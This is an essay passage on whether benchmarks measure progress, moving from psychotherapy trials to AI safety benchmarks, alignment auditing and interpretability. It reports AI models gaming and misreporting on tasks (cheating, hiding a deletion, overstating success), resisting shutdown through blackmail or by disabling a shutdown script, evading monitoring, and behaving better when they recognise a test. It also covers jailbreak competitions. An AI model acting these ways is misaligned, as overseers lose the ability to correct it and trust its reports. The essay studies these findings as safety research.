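The remaining explanation is that newer treatments are not much better than older ones. *Is more psychotherapy a dead horse?* argues that psychotherapists have devised over 500 forms of therapy without improving patients' outcomes. The evidence on parenting programmes, at least, is consistent with this. Researchers have tried alternatives based on mindfulness, emotional coaching and attachment, but none has reduced disruptive behaviour more than the standard approach. Tougher comparisons and better methods may well have hidden modest gains in some areas, but they are unlikely to have hidden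 gains close to those in childhood cancer treatment.

### A working method and an improving one

Showing that a therapy works requires a comparison with patients who do not get it. Showing that a new therapy is progress requires a comparison with the old therapy, and the most direct way to make one is to assign patients at random to one or the other. Such trials have to be much larger, because the difference between two working therapies is likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*, researchers need roughly

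*N* = 31/*d*²

participants in all. That is about 125 for a difference of 0.5, but 3,100 for a difference of 0.1. The trials that Weisz and colleagues collected had 71 participants on average, and only about a tenth had enough to detect even a difference of 0.5 reliably. With the same 31,933 participants, researchers could have run ten trials large enough to detect a difference of 0.1. Clinical psychologists may therefore have made small improvements without being able to tell, and so without knowing which ones to keep.

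Weisz and colleagues suspect that progress has been slow partly because nobody knows how therapies produce their effects. Without that knowledge, researchers tend to repeat what worked before, because they have no good reason to change one part of a therapy rather than another. If so, the weak theories that Meehl complained about have helped to slow progress in treatment. But, as with the Stanford propellers, careful testing can partly make up for weak theory. Doctors achieved much of the progress against childhood leukaemia by adjusting combinations of existing drugs and testing each new combination against the best earlier one.

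A field can also progress without making its treatments more effective for each patient. Parenting programmes now have fewer sessions on average, and their benefits have held steady since about 2000. If the programmes are shorter because they waste less time, families are getting the same benefit for less effort. The programmes have also spread to middle-income countries, where only 2% of trials took place before 2000 but about a third have since 2015. Leijten and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between these countries and richer ones. That is a considerable achievement for a subject whose results so often depend on the setting, although the margin of error was wide.

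Judging psychology by its treatments also changes which parts of it look best. Meehl found Freud's ideas more interesting than behaviour modification, and expected them to outlast most of the theories then in fashion. But in the 1960s, researchers in Oregon stopped treating disruptive children with play therapy based on ideas like Freud's, and began rewarding good behaviour instead. The children improved quickly. By a practical standard this was a clear advance, although the idea behind it was simple. Progress in the decades that followed looks less impressive by the same standard, because parenting programmes still rely on much the same principles and there is no good evidence that they help each family more than they did in 2000.

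## Do AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety?

Trials of a therapy measure something close to what patients want. AI safety researchers want to prevent harm, including kinds of harm that have never happened, and they usually can't measure that directly. Instead they rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tests for scoring and comparing AI systems. A benchmark might measure how often a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, or how often an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, cheats on its work. Better scores are progress in safety only if the systems that earn them cause less harm, and that may stop being true once developers try to raise the scores.

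### How a score comes apart from its goal

Suppose two companies' chatbots each refuse 70% of dangerous requests, both on a benchmark of 100 requests and in everyday use. Company A then trains its chatbot on the benchmark requests, while Company B trains its chatbot on many other kinds of dangerous requests.

| | Refusals on the benchmark | Refusals in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 70% | 70% |
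| Company A, after | 98% | 71% |
| Company B, after | 80% | 80% |

The benchmark was accurate until company A began training its chatbot to score well on it. Now a customer who chooses by score will choose the less safe chatbot. Company A wasn't necessarily dishonest. It may have tried both kinds of training and kept the one that raised the score more.

A benchmark score is a proxy, a quantity that people track because they cannot measure the real goal. A proxy fails when there is an easier way to raise it than achieving the goal. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This is too sweeping, since company B may also have wanted a better score, and it made its chatbot safer.

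AI models can cheat on benchmarks without being told to. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowers the average to 26.1%. Some models' pass rates were up to five times what they were with cheating excluded. Strict warnings not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it.

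### Safety scores that rise with ability

A score can also mislead when nobody cheats, because the test measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can build a more capable model and present its better score as a safety achievement, the practice named in the title.

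They first needed a single number for capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's capability score was a weighted sum of its rescaled results *z*,

capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which spreads the models' scores out as much as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights equal to 1. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, so it was a reasonable summary. Meta's larger Llama-3 model, for example, scored 4.58, and the smaller one scored 1.10.

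Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
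| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

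The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 with capability is therefore hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues judged that around half the benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

Sometimes the result depended on the formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is in its simplest form the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across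 language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores and 0.20 for a measure that leaves accuracy out.

### Is a gain that comes with ability a real gain?

When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, Ren and colleagues infer that it probably measures capability rather than a separate safety property. The correlation alone does not show this. Newer airliners burn less fuel than older ones and crash less often, so fuel economy and safety are correlated across aircraft types. But crash rates do not measure fuel economy, and passengers on the newer airliners are still safer.

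A high correlation matters more when safety researchers claim credit for a gain. If models become more truthful whenever companies make them more capable, safety researchers can't take credit for the whole gain, as Ren and colleagues also argue. They advise researchers to leave problems like untruthfulness to the general improvement of models and work on those that would remain or get worse, such as sycophancy. This is good advice, but it presupposes that models really do become more truthful.

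A correlation between capability and benchmark scores across models is weak evidence even about what deserves credit for the improvement. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which could explain part of the correlation. A better test is to train two copies of the same model, one with the safety method and one without. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have often stopped using such controls, and for that reason prefer benchmarks whose scores do not rise with capability. But a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as they acknowledge, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

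Their figures describe models available in 2024, and the correlations can change when developers change how they train models. Later evidence on cheating suggests that training methods matter. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute as saying that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, "and not just raw capability".

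A real gain in one property can come with a greater hazard. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more truthful but also had more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Nobody can tell from the truthfulness score whether overall risk rose or fell.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the design of 210 safety benchmarks. They recorded which risks each one covered, how it expressed risk in numbers, and how it connected those numbers to harm in the world.

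They found that 170 of the benchmarks tested only for risks researchers already understood, using test cases chosen in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of known types of risk. Five tested for well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety researchers seldom test, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. About two thirds of the benchmarks used a single question and answer, although people often talk to chatbots at length.

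Testing for known risks can be useful, as it is when car makers crash-test for familiar kinds of collision. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of safety in general. The people responsible for the Nimrod made a similar mistake when they took thirty years of flying as proof that the aircraft was safe.

Most of the benchmarks (79%) mainly reported the share of tests a model passed or failed, so a rude remark could count as much as instructions for a bomb. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indications of a trend, but small errors could not explain such large imbalances.

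Their remedies come mainly from risk engineering. One is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind.

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. In a large collection of real chats, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and about 14 in 10,000 concerned hateful content. At these rates, the model would give about 11 unsafe answers on self-harm per million requests and about 69 on hateful content, roughly six times as many, even though its refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

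The calculation assumes that people's requests are worded much like those in the test, and that every answer other than a refusal is unsafe. It also leaves out severity, even though 11 bad answers about self-harm may do more damage than 69 hateful ones. Yu and colleagues therefore want benchmark designers to justify their severity scales, as doctors do when they grade injuries.

The harm a model does also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. Because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, Yu and colleagues estimated that its potential harm was about 14 times as great as Claude's. A health service should pay attention to that difference, but the difference is no reason to think that OpenAI's safety researchers did worse work than Anthropic's,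 since the models had the same failure rate.

Yu and colleagues would also treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, and add a safety margin. This is sensible when the test is easier than real use. But a benchmark of the hardest attacks anyone could find may overstate how often a model fails with ordinary users.

### Average attacks and the worst attack

Attackers are especially hard to represent in a fixed test because they change their methods when a defence works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that a second decade of research on defending AI models against attack may fail to produce meaningful progress.

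In the first decade, researchers mostly studied programs that classify images. They agreed on a problem in which an attacker may change each pixel only slightly and wins if the program misclassifies the image. They still have not solved it, but the problem was defined precisely enough for them to tell.

With language models, there is no agreed definition of a harmful answer and no limit on what an attacker may type. Companies also update their models without notice, so one team often cannot repeat another's test. Researchers commonly use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer would be useless to a criminal. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score, because the two make the same mistakes. A defence can also look safe by refusing everything,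 so researchers need to measure how useful the model remains as well.

Some researchers reply that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks, but say that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved.

The average success rate of attacks on AI models is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do. In a November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, according to *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests. People made over 1,200 attempts each on average, so if every attempt had the same chance, nearly everyone who kept trying would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did, about 130 times each on average. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill probably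 explains much of the difference.

The most resistant model in the competition gave way in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant in 11.4%. That is a large difference, and it would protect the public well against people who give up after a few tries. But if each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts on the most resistant model has a

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a fall in the average rate is enough therefore depends on how much damage a single success can do.

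Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, precisely defined problems, where they can measure progress. They concede that critics may see the field's move to messier problems as healthy, because the messy problems are the real ones. Both kinds of work seem necessary, because researchers can measure progress on a precise problem but still have to find out whether the solution works in other settings.

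### Training on the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer directly. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies had sometimes done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper compared ways of training this behaviour out of the model Claude Sonnet 4. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

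| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which an AI advises people who face a dilemma | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training look equally good on the test alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on giving advice did best, although its training resembled the test much less and used far less text.

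Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

This experiment avoids two of the problems described above. Every version started from the same model, so greater capability cannot explain the differences between them. That model had also finished its initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so that training data could not have included them.

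However, this evidence is weakened by the way the researchers chose the training text. They tried many sets and looked for those that lowered the score on the dilemmas, so they were aiming at the test even when the text did not resemble it. The audit makes it less likely that they just found a lucky combination, but it too covers a limited number of situations, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

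Training on a test also makes the test less useful as a warning. Before the training, Anthropic could tell from a high blackmail rate that something was wrong with the model more generally. Afterwards, the rate was close to zero whether or not the wider problem remained.

### What a comparison at one date can show

Gray Swan's tracker, published on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark that gives agents ordinary computing tasks and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

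| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same 25 scenarios, so the table is good evidence that some cheat far more than others on tasks like these. But it isn't precise enough to establish small differences between models. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true cheating rate could be below Claude Fable 5.2's or well above it.

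In the table, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running old and new models on the same test is a fair way to look for a trend, but two models from one company are very little evidence of one. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon may also differ in size and purpose as well as age. The tracker will be more informative when Gray Swan has run several generations of comparable models on the same scenarios.

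A low rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that uses agents in teams therefore can't rely on a score from tests of agents working alone.

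It is also unclear how strongly a low cheating rate indicates alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed that the two are not the same, but still thought Astra was in a real sense more aligned than an earlier model, Sol. Both points are reasonable, because cheating less is an improvement in itself but may not carry over to situations with other incentives to misbehave.

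### When models recognise a test

A company that cheats on emissions tests can program a car to run more cleanly when it detects a test. An AI model that can tell a test from real use might likewise behave better during the test, even if nobody intended it. Let *r* be the share of test cases that a model recognises, *t* its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and *u* its rate when it does not. The measured rate is then

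*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *u*.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it recognises 80% of test cases, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 95%, they will measure 0.5%. The measured rate has fallen by three quarters, but the model is just as likely as before to misbehave in real use.

Current models try to work out what a test is for, though not always well. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately perform below its ability. When the model tried to guess what the test was measuring, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time. A wrong guess can raise or lower a score, so researchers cannot correct for it simply by assuming that the model is worse than it looks. METR, which also tests AI models, detected more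 cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested before, so the model's attempts to game tests clearly did not make it look good on all of them.

Asking models whether they cheated on a test is not a reliable way to find out. In 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during its tests. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but their answers were unreliable either way.

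### When does a score count as evidence?

A score is better evidence if neither the developers nor the model has seen the test cases. Gray Swan keeps its cases private for this reason. Private cases may still resemble the ones a developer trained on, so testing for a different kind of misbehaviour is also worthwhile, as Kutasov and colleagues did in their audit.

Measuring a trend requires the same test every year, but a test that stays the same gradually leaks and goes out of date. When researchers update a test, they can run some models on both the old and new versions to make the results comparable. Suppose this year's model cheats in 10% of runs on the old test and 20% on a new, harder one. If next year's model cheats in 12% of runs on the new test, it has improved, even though 12% is higher than this year's result on the old test. Researchers also need to record the exact version of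 the model and of any AI judge, because a change in either can look like progress.

The designers should also state how a score relates to harm, so that others can check the steps. Yu and colleagues give a rough example for copyright. A medium-sized service handles about 3.6 million requests a year, about 1% of which might be relevant attempts to get round its safeguards. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. If 0.2% of the failures lead to legal action, with average damages of $31,591, the expected cost is

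3,600,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year.

Several of these numbers are little better than guesses, and Yu and colleagues trust the result only to the nearest power of ten. But anyone who doubts a number can replace it and see how much the result changes.

Finally, researchers should check the scores against what happens in use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample of this size would show only that the rate was below about one in 2,900 sessions.

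User complaints cover a wider range of misbehaviour than benchmarks do, but they are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour because the total number of sessions is unknown. They are still useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that no benchmark covers.

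The engineers who wrote specifications for flying qualities checked their measurements against pilots' opinions. AI safety researchers could similarly rank models by how often they misbehave in real sessions, then check which benchmarks rank them in the same order.

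## Should alignment research aim at understanding or at measurable results?

Engineers who make language models run faster can time a model before and after each change, but alignment researchers often have no comparable test. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of Anthropic complained that people in his field cannot tell whether their work is succeeding. He imagines a researcher who has found a way to stop models cheating on programming tasks, although the same models still flatter their users. Without knowing how the method works, the researcher can't say whether it is progress on alignment or only a fix for one problem. Marks thinks such uncertainty leaves newcomers unsure what to work on, and leaves a few senior people, who disagree with one another, to judge which approaches are working.

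### Audits with a known answer

Marks proposed a four-step procedure to measure progress in alignment auditing, the part of the field in which researchers examine a model for hidden goals and unwanted behaviour.

1. Researchers build a test model with a flaw they have chosen, such as a hidden goal that the model will not admit to.
2. An auditing agent, which is itself an AI system, investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.
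3. The researchers repeat the audit many times and record how often the agent finds the flaw.
4. They give the agent a new tool, or take one away, and run the audits again. The change in the success rate is the tool's score.

When Anthropic first tried this, the agents gained most from interpretability tools and from a tool that searched the model's training data by meaning. Marks suggested that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of test models.

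Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know when the agent has missed it. In an ordinary model, an auditor might report three real faults and overlook a fourth, and nobody would know. The agent can also repeat the audit with no memory of the flaw, which a person who has already found it can't do.

The test models are slow to build. Marks estimated that the first good one took 8 to 12 months of staff time, about 30% of which went into developing a training method. He thought he could build another in 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, a set of twenty would take one person between two and a half and five years. In August 2025 Anthropic had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so it had to adjust its agents on the same model it used to score them, which Marks called "a massive no-no".

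More audits can't make up for too few test models. If a tool raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, researchers need nearly 400 audits with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all those audits use one model with one flaw, researchers learn only that the tool helps find that flaw in that model.

### Are bad metrics worse than none?

In a comment on Marks's post, Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great scientists introduce new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. Kuhn found the same difficulty in comparing theories across a scientific revolution. Ngo added that the larger an advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. Before Darwin, nobody could have listed the puzzles in biology that evolution would explain, and physicists after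 Galileo would not have known which number to try to improve.

Ngo therefore thinks bad metrics are worse than none, because they mislead people. He doesn't mind newcomers being unsure what to do, since the field is confusing and they need to learn to judge research for themselves. He also sees machine learning as a warning. Its researchers concentrated on raising scores instead of explaining how artificial minds work, which he thinks is why alignment is such a serious problem.

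Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none. He was not asking people to invent more metrics but defending one in particular, and he wanted to know what was wrong with it. He also pointed out that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not the result is a number. He thought a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as nuclear physicists did in 1945.

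Marks is right that Ngo's examples do not single out numerical targets. They show that nobody can plan a field's greatest discoveries, but much of the progress in a practical field is more ordinary. Devising a measure can itself be an advance, as it was when engineers turned pilots' opinions into specifications for flying qualities. But Ngo's warning matters more in testing for hidden goals than in measuring speed. Users will soon notice that a model is slow even if engineers timed it badly, whereas a model with a hidden goal may pass an audit that measures the wrong thing, and nobody will complain until it acts on that goal.

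Since their exchange, measurable goals have gained another advantage because AI agents can now work towards them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had not worked on. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with ones where only fallible human judgement can decide whether a method works, so an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed.

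Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the result, still called it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research. If agents can raise almost any score people give them, choosing the right score becomes more important. Marks could argue from this that the field urgently needs good measures, and Ngo could argue that bad ones will do damage faster.

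### How good are the test models?

Two other researchers raised doubts about this measure. Fabien Roger thought the hardest and most valuable part of the work was building good test models. He expected most methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on any given model, so he cared much less about a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% than about a tool that clearly solved a case nobody could solve before.

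Roger also expected a tool's success to vary greatly from one test model to another, which makes averages misleading. Suppose tools A and C always find the same two of four kinds of flaw and never find the others, while tool B does the reverse. All three average 50%. Someone who already has A should add B rather than C, but the averages don't show this. Publishing the results for each kind of flaw would be better.

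Marks agreed about the test models but took small changes in the score more seriously than Roger did. One of Marks's own observations supports Roger, however. He noted that the hard part of an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, which is then fairly easy to check. If an agent thinks of it in 10% of audits, and the audits are independent, 30 audits will produce it at least once with a probability of

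1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If the agent never thinks of it, more audits won't help. So for a company that can afford many audits, going from 0% to 10% is worth more than going from 50% to 60%.

Ryan Greenblatt, who supported the proposal overall, was most worried that the test models would be too unlike the systems he fears. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can learn a lot just by provoking them and watching what they do. Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. If he is right, tools for questioning a model will score too high in tests on current models, and tools for looking inside it will score too low. He also warned that a tool may help an AI auditor that stops working on a problem too early, but add little for a person who can put in more effort.

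Marks had listed similar weaknesses himself. The developers of the first test model had trained it on documents that more or less stated its hidden goal, so an auditor who found one had most of the answer. He wanted to add faults that had arisen naturally, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Developers know about such faults from use, but may not know about all of them.

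Roger and Greenblatt doubt this particular metric, and better test models could resolve their doubts. Ngo objected to guiding a young science by any target chosen in advance. He would accept such a target for engineering, but he thinks engineers will not get far without a firm scientific foundation. He and Marks therefore disagree partly about how much scientific groundwork alignment still needs.

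### How interpretability changed its aim

Interpretability researchers have already changed their standard of progress once. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the work of the time as a foundation for what researchers hoped to do later. In the long term, researchers at Anthropic aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact.

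An early obstacle was that single neurons, the small units that make up a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a neuron in an image-recognition network reacted to a cat's face but also to the front of a car. The usual explanation was that networks pack more concepts into their neurons than there are neurons. Researchers tried to unpack them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at some point, and rewrites it approximately as a sum:

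activation ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern meant to represent one concept, and each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. Most of the *f*s should be zero. Researchers scored an autoencoder by how closely it reproduced the activations with a given number of non-zero *f*s.

Neel Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on this work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why they had come to regard the score as a mistake. The error fell, but they could not say what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on one would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The autoencoders were good for finding unexpected facts, such as that a model has an internal signal for whether it recognises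 a person or thing.

This history partly supports both Marks and Ngo. The researchers had a number to improve and it misled them, as Ngo would have expected. They discovered this by setting themselves more useful tasks, which is what Marks recommends.

The team now starts from a real goal, chooses a task that can be tested on current models, and asks whether success on that task would convince it of progress toward the goal. It tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal workings.

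A case from Anthropic did require looking inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with being tested. When the team subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the true rate may not be 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have had side effects.

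Google DeepMind gives three main reasons for the change of aim. Newer models show more of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about, so there is more to test. Progress towards complete explanation had been disappointing. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that reason at length and use other software. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. But Nanda's team does not want all such work to stop, and calls it "one bet among several".

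Ngo objected to this plan too. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he asked readers to imagine Newton predicting how mechanics would change the world before inventing it. Other commenters replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

Lindsey takes a position between these two. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not for guiding the research. In one project he supervised, a team with no definite goal spent a month or two studying the character that a chatbot adopts. The team found a pattern of activations that seemed to correspond to that character, and only then asked whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to manipulate. Marks also likes tests that researchers design after they have an insight.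 Using metrics this way leaves researchers free to explore and can still show that an insight is worthless, but it doesn't help a newcomer decide where to start.

### Turning activations into text

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well.

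Lindsey also thought the need had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but it may not be for later models. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

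One of the new tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models: the first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original, so the description has to carry a lot of information about the activation.

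Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test of the kind Marks had proposed, and auditing agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. Marks co-wrote the paper, so the result is not independent support for his measure, but it shows that researchers can use the measure to compare tools.

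The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Suppose an activation represents a nurse in Leeds and the description mentions a doctor in Leeds. The second model might still rebuild the activation fairly well, because the two ideas are similar. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, offers a tool whose output is easier to check. Given a pattern of activations *d*, it writes a passage meant to produce an activation *a* that points in the same direction, as measured by

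similarity = (*a* · *d*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*d*‖),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Anyone can run the original model on the passage and see whether it works. But someone still has to interpret the passage. If it describes a hotel in Paris, the pattern might represent hotels, Paris or holidays.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its work. A model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima might represent "Peru" without writing it. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version of the lens that finds such intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions did.

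Anthropic already runs some production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That limit is sensible because a monitor produces the same reassuring text when it misses a dangerous thought as when there is none to find.

### The case for a full explanation

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His first argument is that two models may behave alike for different reasons, one because it shares its developers' goals and the other because it is waiting for an opportunity to act on its own. Researchers who understood the mechanism could tell them apart. His second argument is that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

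Gao wants measurable progress too, but he would measure how faithfully an explanation describes the model. To test whether a small set of parts explains some behaviour, researchers replace everything outside the set with average values and see whether the behaviour persists. In 2022 a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen components. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team built new models to be easy to interpret, so this does not show that ordinary models have become easier to explain. Gao also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

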